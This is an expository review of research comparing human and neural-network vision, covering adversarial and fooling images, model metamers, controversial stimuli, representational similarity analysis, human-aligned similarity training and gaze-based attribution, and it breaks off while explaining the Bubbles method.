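Zhou and Firestone doubted that people had truly recognised a bagel. They distinguished between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A network's fixed list of labels can't express this difference.

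Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, began by objecting to how agreement had been counted. The figure of 88% included everyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 images, and half of those who matched it on one. By that standard, about 45% of people choosing labels at random would agree with the network. The average participant matched it on only 10% of the images, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on even half. For about three quarters of the images, the label people chose most often was not the network's.

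Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people's agreement with the network depended on the answer options. They took ten of the images, including a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", and offered four labels for each. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the three alternatives were random, but 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared some visible feature with the image (for the orange curve, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp"). Chance was 25%. The researchers had picked these alternatives to be tempting, which made the task harder, but someone shown a photograph of a volcano would not hesitate between "volcano" and "table lamp". The network was also more than 99% confident even though its 1,000 options included all these labels.

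Agreement also depended on the images. It was above chance for all eight static-like images in Zhou and Firestone's study, but for none of the new ones that Dujmović and colleagues generated for AlexNet and ResNet-18. They also tested 20 fooling images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People's agreement fell slightly below chance when the alternative labels were tempting, so images that fool many networks are not especially meaningful to people.

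### Faint changes to photographs

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, studied image alterations that leave the original object obvious. Elsayed and colleagues had found effects on people who saw images for a few hundredths of a second, but in the main experiments of the 2023 study, people could look for as long as they liked.

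In the most informative of these, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, and had to say which looked more like a cat. One version had a faint alteration that pushed networks towards "cat", and the other had one that pushed them towards "truck". Both plainly showed an omelette, so the obvious content did not help participants choose. In other blocks of trials, they had to say which looked more like a truck, so they could not succeed on both questions by always picking the sharper or less distorted picture.

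The smallest alteration changed each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. On 52% of trials at this setting, people chose the image that the networks' responses predicted. This was reliably above 50% with 389 participants, and the effect grew with the size of the alteration. A network not used to generate the images chose the predicted one 85.3% of the time.

Alterations from a convolutional network and from an attention-based one both swayed people's choices, with no reliable difference in strength. When people had to choose directly between the two kinds, they more often picked the image from the attention-based network, whose alterations tended to follow edges in the photograph. But the correlation between people's choices and the strength of the edges was only 0.16, so edges explain little of what swayed them. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are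 both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

### Why the three results are compatible

The experiments used different numbers of options, so their raw percentages are hard to compare. One way to put them on a common scale is

share above guessing = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula gives the share of images for which people knew the network's answer, assuming they guessed blindly on the rest. The table applies it to the published averages.

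| Task | Agreement with the expected answer | Chance | Share above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images: network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Same images: network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Same images: all 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Ten fooling images: three random alternatives | 49.8% | 25% | 33% |
| Same images: three tempting alternatives | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |
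| Faintly altered photographs: people | 52% | 50% | 4% |
| Faintly altered photographs: a network | 85.3% | 50% | 71% |

If people had recognised the network's object in 48% of the fooling images, a longer list of labels would have lowered that figure only slightly. Choosing from 48 labels is more tiring than choosing from two, but that can hardly explain a fall to 8%. People were probably ruling out labels that didn't fit, which works better when the only alternative to "bagel" is "pinwheel" than when it is "pretzel".

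Zhou and Firestone showed that many fooling images have visible features that fit the network's label. Dujmović and colleagues showed that these features usually fit many other labels too. Veerabadran and colleagues showed that people respond to some of the same features even when the features are very faint, but far more weakly than networks do. A choice between two options is a sensitive test for a slight preference, but it can't distinguish that preference from recognition.

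### Model metamers

A model metamer is a synthesised image that a model represents almost identically to a natural one at a chosen stage of processing. Any remaining differences between the two images have little effect on the model's representation at that stage. The name comes from colour vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths are metamers if they look identical. Model metamers can test any stage of a network, whereas adversarial images usually test its final output.

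Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, began with a photograph and recorded the network's activity A at one stage. They then fed the network an image of random noise, which favours no category, and recorded its activity A′ at the same stage. The mismatch is

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where the bars mean the length of a vector. Over 24,000 small steps, they changed the pixels of the noise image to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stayed fixed. Each stage works only from the output of earlier ones, so an image that matches the photograph at one stage also matches it at every later stage and gets the same label. The researchers kept only metamers that the network gave the same label as the photograph, and whose match was much better than random pairs of images would produce.

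If a late stage keeps the information that a cat is present but discards its pose and the lighting, a metamer might show a cat in another pose, and people would still call it a cat. If people can't recognise the metamer, the network has discarded information that they need. If they can recognise it, that proves much less, because a network that copied its input unchanged would produce metamers that look just like the photographs, yet it couldn't recognise anything.

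The experiment used 400 photographs from 16 categories. People saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons, much as in the cue-conflict experiment. They recognised metamers from the early stages of the networks, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was near chance by the last stage in all ten standard networks, five of which had been trained on datasets larger than the usual ImageNet set. Many of the late metamers looked like noise to people, although the networks classified them as easily as the photographs. People's answers to these images had no reliable pattern, which suggests that they were guessing rather than seeing some other object.

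Training methods that might seem to make a network more humanlike did not help. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on repainted ImageNet photographs, which raises shape bias. A network can therefore prefer shape to texture and still discard information that people need. Four of the first five networks ranked between 1st and 11th on a benchmark for predicting brain recordings, but across 26 networks the benchmark scores had no significant correlation with how well people recognised the metamers. This supports Bowers and colleagues' argument that a network can predict brain recordings well while processing images differently from people.

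Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks, which, like people, mostly failed to recognise those from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the various networks, people and other networks tended to recognise the same metamers. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network. Yet networks make similar mistakes on altered photographs. Training on the same photographs probably pushes networks towards similar answers on related images but does not determine their responses to very different images.

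Adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarially altered images with their correct labels, reduced these peculiarities. People recognised the metamers of such networks better in every case, although those from late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs. Other networks also recognised them better. Training with random alterations of the same size did not have this benefit.

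The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that networks become more humanlike as they become harder to fool. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to adversarial images was not significantly correlated with how recognisable the metamers were. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally resistant. One had extra filtering to avoid the distortions that arise when a network shrinks its grids, and people recognised its metamers from intermediate stages much better than the other's.

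People might also have peculiarities, so that one person's metamers would look like noise to another. This method can't test that in people, because it requires access to the activity and connections of the whole system. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design reduce the peculiarities of networks, so a recognition system need not have so many. That is a good reason to think the peculiarities are avoidable, but it doesn't show that people lack them. *MAME*, published in 2026, describes a partial solution in which people's responses guide the search for metamers.

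### Newer tests on transformers

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to remove the peculiarities of individual networks by matching one image to several networks in turn, since an image that matches four networks can't depend on a quirk of only one. The late-layer metamers remained recognisable when made with four convolutional networks, but not with four transformers. Adversarially trained transformers produced metamers that looked natural, but other networks often failed to identify them.

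Lukas and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks produce more humanlike metamers, but they used about 25 other networks, not people, to judge whether the images were recognisable. Feather and colleagues' results provide some support for this method, since people and networks mostly recognised the same metamers. But people and networks could easily disagree about the natural-looking images from transformers. Lukas and colleagues note that small changes can make networks misclassify an image that people still identify easily. Their results are therefore better evidence about which networks recognise one another's metamers than about which networks see as people do.

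A metamer search also finds only some of the images that a network treats alike. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a method that keeps a response fixed while moving the image's representation at another stage as far as possible from the original photograph's. The tests included vision transformers, one of them trained as part of CLIP. Metamers were closer to the original photographs than other natural images were, while the new method's images were much further away. People might therefore recognise all of a network's metamers even though the network ignores other differences that matter to them.

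### Images that divide two models

Ordinary images are an inefficient way to find out which of two networks is the better model of people. Suppose two networks each classify 99% of 1,000 handwritten digits correctly. Each makes ten errors, so they can disagree on at most 20 images. They give the same labels to the other 980 or more, so people's answers on those images can't be used to tell which is the better model.

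Now suppose that A confidently labels an image "7" and B confidently labels it "3". If people see a 7, that is evidence against B, and if they see a 3, it is evidence against A. If they see neither, it is evidence against both. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated such images with the score

c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability, according to A, that the image contains a 7. If A gives 0.95 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, and B gives 0.90 for a 3 and 0.20 for a 7, the score is 0.80. The researchers required at least 0.75. An ordinary 7 that both networks recognise scores close to zero, because p_B(3) is close to zero. Their procedure started from noise and changed the pixels to raise the score.

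People rated how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present, and they could rate all ten at zero. They therefore did not have to pick a label for an image that meant nothing to them, which avoided the problem Dujmović and colleagues found with forced choice.

Most of the nine digit-recognition models were discriminative, which means they had learned only to map images to labels. A generative model also learns what the images themselves are like. The best example here, Analysis by Synthesis, had a separate model of each digit's appearance and chose the digit whose model best accounted for the image. When Golan and colleagues generated images to make two discriminative networks disagree, people usually couldn't recognize a digit in them, which counted against both networks. But people almost always saw a digit in the images generated to make a discriminative network disagree with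 Analysis by Synthesis, and it was the digit that Analysis by Synthesis had chosen.

A second experiment used small colour photographs from ten categories, seven models and 60 people. The best model was a hybrid, trained both to classify images and to model their distribution. One of the discriminative networks it outperformed had the same architecture, so the difference must have come from how the hybrid was trained and used. No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling.

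These rankings depend on the mix of images, and controversial images made up about 88% of each set. On ordinary digits alone, the discriminative networks predicted people's ratings better than Analysis by Synthesis did. On ordinary photographs, a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet did best. The hybrid was not reliably better than the adversarially trained networks on controversial photographs alone. Golan and colleagues point out that a correct model of human recognition should predict people's ratings best on every kind of image, which none of these models did.

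Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, studied the same family of hybrids more systematically. These networks learn from both parts of

log p(image, label) = log p(label | image) + log p(image)

The first term on the right rewards correct classification, and the second rewards learning which images are probable. The researchers trained 11 networks with the same architecture and data, varying only the weight on each term. They compared the networks with people on six benchmarks, including error consistency, shape bias and judgements of how glossy a surface looks. The most humanlike network was always a hybrid, often one with roughly equal weights.

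This strengthens the case that learning what images are like makes a classifier more humanlike, and shows that a purely generative network is not the best choice. But the benchmarks didn't use controversial images, which are designed to make the networks disagree, so the study doesn't show whether the best hybrids would also win on those. Chang Ortega and colleagues also cite evidence that removing fine detail from a discriminative network's input reproduces part of the apparent advantage of generative models. Some of that advantage may therefore come from relying less on fine detail.

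### Are the images too strange?

Many of these images are unlike anything people or networks normally see. Training shapes a network's responses to photographs, and many different networks can fit the same photographs equally well, so they unsurprisingly behave differently on images that look like noise. A critic could say this behaviour is arbitrary and has little to do with recognising a cat.

Golan and colleagues reply that correlated features are a problem. A network might tell pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners tend to use phones and wildlife photographers use better equipment, and testing it on more ordinary photographs would not reveal this. Unusual images show how a network generalises when its training provides no direct guidance. People have no experience of these images either, yet they often agree that nothing in them is recognisable,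 and a model of human vision should predict that.

The networks' behaviour is also less arbitrary than the objection implies. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to people even though the networks never trained on them, so general improvements can carry over to very unusual images.

The reply is convincing when the claim is that a network processes images as people do. It is less convincing against the more modest claim that a network predicts how people classify ordinary photographs. Discriminative networks made those predictions best in Golan and colleagues' own experiments. But the strangeness of the images can't explain every difference between networks and people. In Veerabadran and colleagues' study, the most faintly altered photographs were almost identical to ordinary ones, and networks still responded to the alterations far more strongly than people did.

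Controversial images don't have to look strange either. If two networks disagree about natural-looking images, the procedure can produce such images. Researchers can also search large collections for real photographs on which networks disagree, as Golan and colleagues suggest. That would answer the objection directly, but it would miss any differences between the networks that don't show up on ordinary photographs.

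## Similarity judgements and internal representations

A person and a network can both label photographs of a cat, a dog and a car correctly but differ on whether the dog is more like the cat or the car. Recognition tests miss this difference because they record only the chosen category. A network turns each photograph into a vector, and the distance between two vectors is the closest thing it has to a person's sense of how alike two things are. Researchers can therefore compare these distances directly with people's similarity judgements.

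### How people judge likeness

The simplest way to measure perceived similarity is to ask people to rate how similar two pictures are on a numerical scale. But one person may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and people may not be able to put a number on how similar two things seem. In multi-arrangement tasks, people move pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect how alike they are. In the odd-one-out task, they see three pictures and choose the one most different from the other two. Someone who picks the car from a cat, a dog and a car must find the cat and the dog the most similar pair. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, point out that this task doesn't require people to share a scale or to be conscious of how similar two things seem.

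Much of the recent work uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart and colleagues asked 5,301 online workers to pick the odd one out of three objects, and gathered 1.46 million choices. The public set has since grown to 4.7 million, which is still small compared with the about 1.06 billion possible triplets. The answer is obvious for some triplets (cat, dog, candelabra) but not for others (knife, table, candelabra). To measure how much people agree, Hebart and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 1,000 triplets. They estimated that a perfect predictor would match 67.22% of individual choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

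A network can take the same test without any training for it. The usual measure of similarity between two of its vectors, x and y, is

similarity(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x · y multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. If a network gives 0.8 for the cat and the dog, 0.3 for the cat and the car, and 0.2 for the dog and the car, the cat and the dog are its closest pair and the car is its odd one out.

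### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008, compares all the distances at once. It has four steps.

1. Choose a set of images and present them to both systems.
2. For each system, measure how far apart it places every pair of images. For people this can come from ratings or arrangements, for a network from its vectors, and for a brain from recordings.
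3. Put each system's distances in a table with a row and a column for every image. The two halves of the table are mirror images, so keep only the half above the diagonal, which has n(n − 1)/2 entries for n images.
4. Correlate the two lists of entries. Researchers often use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances and not on their units.

A set of 118 images gives 6,903 pairs. The method is popular because it avoids a difficult matching problem. The 4,096 units in a network layer have no counterparts in a person's arrangement of pictures on a screen, but the layer and the arrangement both yield a table of the same size.

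### How the choice of images can decide the result

Suppose that one observer responds only to shape and another only to texture. Each places two images at distance 0 if they match on the property it uses, and at distance 1 if they don't. The test set contains two cats with fur and two elephants with elephant skin. Both observers place the cats at distance 0 from each other, the elephants at distance 0 from each other, and every cat at distance 1 from every elephant. Their tables of distances are identical and correlate at 1, although the observers respond to different properties.

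Now suppose that the researcher crosses the two properties, so that each shape appears once with each texture.

| Pair of images | Shape observer | Texture observer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with fur, cat with elephant skin | 0 | 1 |
| Elephant with fur, elephant with elephant skin | 0 | 1 |
| Cat with fur, elephant with fur | 1 | 0 |
| Cat with elephant skin, elephant with elephant skin | 1 | 0 |
| Cat with fur, elephant with elephant skin | 1 | 1 |
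| Cat with elephant skin, elephant with fur | 1 | 1 |

Each column has a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 2/9. The covariance is 2/6 − 4/9 = −1/9, so the correlation is (−1/9) / (2/9) = −0.5. The observers are the same as before, and only the images have changed.

The correlation is negative also because of the choice of images. No image appears twice, so any two that share a shape must differ in texture. With k shapes crossed with k textures, the correlation is −1/k, which is −0.1 for ten of each and approaches zero as the set grows. Ordinary photographs are closer to the first test set than to the second, so a high correlation on them is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Bowers and colleagues made the same argument about prediction in general.

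Two photographs with similar pixels tend to get similar vectors from almost any network, so every network's table of similarities between images partly reflects the pixels. This can make even networks with random weights look alike. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a correction for this effect. With the correction, the first layers of two random ResNets had a similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.72 for a trained ResNet and its fine-tuned version.

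Different layers of the same network can be equally hard to tell apart. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* describes a remedy similar to the controversial images of Golan and colleagues. The researchers started with 16 images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until the distance tables of 12 layers were as different as possible. Sets of 16 natural photographs gave much more similar tables, so photographs would be less useful for working out which layer best matches a brain area.

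Comparisons of internal representations can mislead even when the images are better chosen. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of their input, and varied how difficult the properties were to compute. Networks that had learned the same two properties should have looked most alike, followed by those with one property in common. Representational similarity analysis distorted this pattern, because more of a network's activity reflects properties that are simple or learned early, even when the network reports the harder ones just as accurately. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) identifies symmetry among the images as another confound.

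How well a network appears to match the brain can also depend on whether researchers reweight its features before the comparison. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that networks with various architectures predicted human visual areas equally well after training and fitting. A ranking made without reweighting may therefore partly reflect how strongly each network expresses the relevant features, rather than whether it has them.

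How well a model matches the brain also depends on which is used to predict the other. In November 2026, researchers at York University in Canada reported that models predicted the responses of recorded neurons well, but that the neurons were much worse at predicting many of the models' internal features (WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026)). UA.News' *Researchers find a discrepancy between AI and brain mechanisms* adds that the researchers found no such asymmetry when they compared one brain with another. A model can therefore contain most of what it needs to predict a brain's responses and also many features that the brain lacks. The usual test, which predicts neural responses from model features, would not penalise it for the extra features.

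### What brings networks closer to human judgements

Muttenthaler and colleagues used THINGS to find out which features of a network or its training bring its similarity judgements closer to people's. Better classification hardly helped, with a correlation of only 0.099 between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the odd-one-out task across their networks. The number of adjustable weights made no difference.

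Comparing networks that differed only in architecture or only in training separated the effects of the two. ResNet-50s trained with different objectives, the mathematical goals that training optimises, gave quite different results. Different architectures trained with the same objective scored about the same, although their ImageNet accuracies varied a lot. The objective also mattered among networks that learned without labels. Networks that learned to represent altered copies of one photograph similarly and different photographs differently did better than those that learned only to represent the copies similarly.

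The training images also made a large difference. Image–text models and a vision transformer trained on a very large labelled collection were closer to people than networks trained on ImageNet alone. But networks trained on EcoSet, a collection meant to produce more humanlike vision, were further from people than ImageNet networks with the same architectures.

The researchers then asked how much of the remaining gap came from how the networks weighted the information they already had. They kept each network fixed and learned a matrix W that transformed its vectors:

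S_ij = (Wx_i) · (Wx_j)

P(i and j are the closest pair) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

W was trained to maximise the probability of people's choices, then tested on objects left out of training. The image–text models and the large transformer reached 60% to 61.5% accuracy, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The same W also improved the match with two multi-arrangement datasets, which used different people, different pictures and a different task, so it probably had not just captured quirks of the odd-one-out data. Much of the information needed to match human judgements was evidently already in the networks but wrongly weighted, as Cutler and colleagues found when they retrained only the final layer of ViT.

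More data alone may not close the rest of the gap. The image–text models had trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, yet all were about equally close to people. The networks captured food and animals well but had trouble with sports equipment and royal objects, especially if they had trained only on ImageNet. People group a crown with a throne, though the two look very different, because they know what kings and queens are. Monkeys seem to have a similar limitation to the networks. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, reports that monkeys can extend a rule such as animate versus inanimate to new pictures but fail with culturally defined categories, so they behave more like networks trained on images alone than like people. Part of the gap may therefore come from a difference in knowledge rather than in vision.

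### Teaching networks human similarities

Muttenthaler and colleagues had suggested that networks might need an additional form of supervision. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried using human judgements for this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They argued that networks capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. In one ordinary vision transformer, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

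Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers built a teacher model to supply more of them. They took the image half of SigLIP, an image–text model, and learned a linear transformation of its vectors from THINGS. They fitted the transformation to estimated choice probabilities rather than to the choices themselves, so the teacher also learned which triplets people disagree on. It matched 61.7% of human choices on test data, against a ceiling of 66.67%.

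They then used the teacher's vectors to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters. Every new triplet contained two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gave each pair in the triplet a probability of being the closest. Finally, they fine-tuned a range of student networks to reproduce these probabilities by minimising

Σ p_teacher · log(p_teacher / p_student)

over the three pairs, which is zero when teacher and student agree exactly. A penalty kept the students' weights close to their original values so that they would not lose the fine distinctions they had already learned. The researchers call the resulting set of labelled triplets AligNet.

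The student models were tested against odd-one-out judgements collected from 473 people on three types of triplet. Some triplets contained three broadly different things, others three things from one category, and others two things from one category and one from another. The table shows how often models matched the majority human choice.

| Type of triplet | Before alignment | After alignment | Agreement between people |
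|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Across a category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

As the researchers had predicted, the largest gains were on comparisons between broadly different things, where the worst model had done little better than guessing. The gains were smaller within categories, and some models had little room to improve at category boundaries. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two vision-language models, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better unaligned networks, but did clearly worse than the aligned ones. Exposure to language is evidently not enough to produce humanlike similarity judgements, although both models are now old.

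Some aligned models scored higher than people's agreement with one another, but this doesn't mean they understand human similarity better than people do. If four out of five people choose the lizard and one chooses the fern, comparing each person with the majority of the other four gives 80% agreement. A model that chooses the lizard matches the overall majority and scores 100%. Agreement between people is therefore a useful benchmark, but not a strict noise ceiling.

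The students also improved on tasks outside the odd-one-out format. Their correlations with similarity ratings rose up to 6.3-fold and those with multi-arrangement data up to 14.47-fold. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a correlation can't exceed 1 and the original must therefore have been below about 0.07.

Alignment also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset when the networks had to learn each category from a single labelled example. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Lizards moved closer to other animals and further from plants in the networks' representations.

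This reorganisation came partly from how the researchers chose the triplets. Every triplet included two photographs from the same cluster, which emphasised broad categories before the teacher had labelled anything, and the paper attributes the change to both the sampling and the labels. Still, when the aligned model and an unaligned baseline gave different judgements of how images were related, every participant in a follow-up study agreed more with the aligned model.

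### The dimensions behind the distances

An odd-one-out score doesn't reveal which properties of the objects produced the choices. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, tried to identify these properties for people and for the convolutional network VGG-16. They treated the network as another participant, using its responses to 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects to generate 20 million odd-one-out choices, which they compared with the 4.7 million human ones.

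For each set of choices, they described every object by a vector, a short list of numbers that each measured one dimension, such as how round the object was or how much it had to do with food. They adjusted the numbers until the vectors predicted the choices. The numbers could not be negative, and most had to be close to zero. Without such constraints the dimensions would be arbitrary, because rotating all the vectors together changes the numbers but not the similarities between objects.

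The procedure found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The human dimensions accounted for 91.2% of the variation in similarity that any model could explain, given the noise in the data. Two experts then judged whether each dimension was mainly visual (round, green, stringy), mainly semantic (food, technology) or a mixture. Semantic dimensions dominated in people. The network, like four others, relied more on visual and mixed dimensions, such as "green and organic". The visual bias also appeared in an independent check based on text, so it can't be just a product of the experts' opinions.

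Some of the network's dimensions represented roundness, boxiness or a tubelike form, so it encoded more shape than its cue-conflict answers would suggest. The human results don't show that human vision is mainly semantic, because people had already recognised the objects when they chose an odd one out and could use what they knew about food or tools. The experiment compares what people consider relevant to similarity with what a classifier encodes just before its answer, and these are not quite the same kind of thing.

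The most useful result for explaining networks is that the network's dimensions looked more humanlike than they were. Mahner and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find the image regions that drove each dimension, generated new images that scored highly on it, and changed the colour, shape and background of existing images. The results mostly fitted the labels people had given the dimensions. But when they compared the network's dimensions directly with the human ones, they found substantial differences. The network's dimensions only approximated the human properties and were less consistent. For example, a dimension labelled "food" may miss some foods or respond to things that only look like food.

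A network can agree with people at a coarse level, placing animals far from tools, but arrange individual animals quite differently. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating fine- and coarse-grained structural correspondences between deep neural networks*, address this with unsupervised alignment, which tries to match two sets of objects using only the distances between objects within each set, not the objects' identities. If the method matches the network's cat to people's dog, the network and people may agree about animals in general but not about cats.

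Networks also share many dimensions with one another. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions and found some that recurred across network architectures and training objectives. Some of these shared dimensions captured simple image statistics, and others captured semantic properties. Such overlap may help explain why very different networks get such similar scores.

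### Texture in the brain and in networks

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) argues that networks resemble the brain mainly in how they process texture. If so, a good match with brain recordings would be little evidence that networks recognise objects as people do. Many researchers have taken networks' success at predicting brain responses as evidence that brains and networks recognise objects by the same computations. Yet making networks better at recognising objects doesn't reliably make them better at predicting brain responses, which would be puzzling if shared computations explained the match.

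Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, had tested the same idea with electrodes on the scalps of 57 people. They used three versions of 200 THINGS photographs: the original, the object without its background, and a scramble that kept the texture but removed any recognisable object. They made the scrambles from the same kind of sums over filter responses that style transfer uses. Each image appeared 20 times for 100 milliseconds, which makes 12,000 presentations.

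Loke and colleagues calculated distance tables from recordings at 22 electrodes at the back of the head and from the layers of five networks, one of them a vision transformer. They fitted the network tables to part of the brain data and predicted the rest. When people looked at the original photographs, the networks' responses to the photographs predicted the brain signals only marginally better than the networks' responses to the scrambled versions did. The match was closest when people looked at the scrambled versions.

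This is good evidence that a network can predict brain signals without using the form of the object, but weaker evidence that texture is the main thing brains and networks share. The scrambles kept much of the colour and fine detail of the originals, and scalp recordings from the first half second probably respond strongly to both. The filter responses came from a network close to one of the five, VGG-19, so the scrambles preserved the kind of information that such networks use. The pictures without a background still showed the objects' fur or metal surfaces, so silhouettes, which have form but almost no texture, would have been a fairer test of whether form contributes.

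Independent evidence suggests that part of the human visual system is surprisingly insensitive to form. Jagadeesh and Gardner, in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, found that brain areas thought to underlie object perception distinguished between images of different categories, but did not distinguish photographs of objects from scrambled images with matching features. ImageNet networks were similarly insensitive. People see the difference immediately, so information about how the features are arranged must either come from other areas or be read out from these areas in a way the analysis did not capture. A network could therefore match these areas well and still fail to distinguish images that people easily tell apart.

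Having "texture-like" representations also doesn't mean that a network perceives texture as people do. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) compared the texture information in a variety of convolutional networks with human perception of textures. Networks that did better on Brain-Score did not match human texture perception any more closely. Networks and the brain may therefore both be sensitive to local patterns but differ in which patterns they represent as similar.

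### Human distances or human reasons?

Training a network on human similarity judgements clearly makes the distances between its representations more humanlike. Whether it also makes the network group things for the same reasons as people depends partly on what counts as a reason. Someone may group a lizard with a dog because both are animals, and may recognise the lizard as an animal by the arrangement of its head, legs and tail. The first reason is a property the two share, and the second is the visual evidence for it.

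AligNet seems to have improved how networks use shared properties. The student networks got better at learning a category from a single example and at recognising members of a category from groups absent from their training. A network that had only memorised distances between particular photographs would not have improved on these tasks.

There is much less reason to think that the models came to rely on more humanlike visual cues. The teacher was a linear transformation of SigLIP's vectors, so human judgements could change how much each of SigLIP's features counted but not how SigLIP extracted them from the pixels. If SigLIP identified lizards by their scales, the teacher did too. Fine-tuning then changed the students' own weights, but it only trained them to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, so it didn't favour humanlike cues over others that produced the same probabilities.

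After alignment, the models also tended to be more uncertain about triplets that people answered slowly. For triplets of broadly different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.184 before alignment to about 0.5 afterwards. Nobody trained the models on response times, so the correlation could reflect a process they share with people. But the models could also have acquired it from the teacher, without anything like human deliberation, because the teacher had learned how divided people were about each triplet and people are probably slower on triplets that divide them.

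People also judge similarity for more varied reasons than a fixed set of distances can capture. Given a red apple, a fire engine and a banana, one person may pick the fire engine as the odd one out because it isn't food, and another may pick the banana because it isn't red. The majority choice hides this difference. If the third picture draws people's attention to colour, the apple and the fire engine may also seem more alike, whereas these models give the pair the same similarity score whatever the third picture shows. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem of context.

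Images that vary shape and texture independently would be a better test of which visual evidence the models use than more photographs. If an aligned network places a cat with elephant skin near other cats, and a cat with normal fur but rearranged parts further away, it is using the animal's shape. If it does the opposite, it has learned to group cats with dogs but still recognises a cat by its fur.

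## Which parts of an image people and models rely on

A network that groups cats with dogs may rely on their heads, their fur or the sofas they often lie on. To find out, researchers can compare the parts of a photograph that matter to the network with the parts that matter to people. They map the first with an attribution method and the second from people's behaviour, then measure how well the two maps agree. But a region can matter to people in several ways, and the attribution map may be wrong about which regions the network uses.

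### Looking at a region, pointing to it and needing it

Researchers have known for nearly a century that different people look at similar places when they search for or recognise an object. In *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021) compared the gaze of 45 people with Grad-CAM maps from three convolutional networks. Each photograph appeared well to one side, so people had to move their eyes to it. On half the trials it disappeared after 150 milliseconds and people chose its category from a list of 12. On the other half it stayed for three seconds and they rated how pleasant and how arousing it was. One of the networks, vNet, has filters that cover a larger area with each layer, as receptive fields do along the ventral stream. Its maps matched people's gaze better than an ordinary ResNet's did. Agreement also depended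 on the object's category and on whether it was animate, but not on how difficult the image was.

Where people look is a rough guide to which parts of an image they use to recognise it. They have time for about one fixation in 150 milliseconds, but they see much more than the point they fixate, so someone looking at a cat's flank may recognise the cat by its ears. People also tend to look near the middle of a picture.

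Where people look also depends on their task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, used gaze recordings of people naming the object in a photograph and of people explaining, as if to a young child, why a given label fitted. The Grad-CAM maps of two image classifiers were more similar to gaze during explaining than to gaze during naming. A likely reason is that people naming an object look only until they have seen enough to name it, while people explaining a label look at everything relevant.

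A method called Bubbles, which Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced in 2001, measures the effect of a region on recognition. It hides the picture behind a screen with a few small windows in random places and asks what the picture shows. Over many trials, the experimenter calculates for each region

usefulness = correct trials with the region visible / all trials with the region visible

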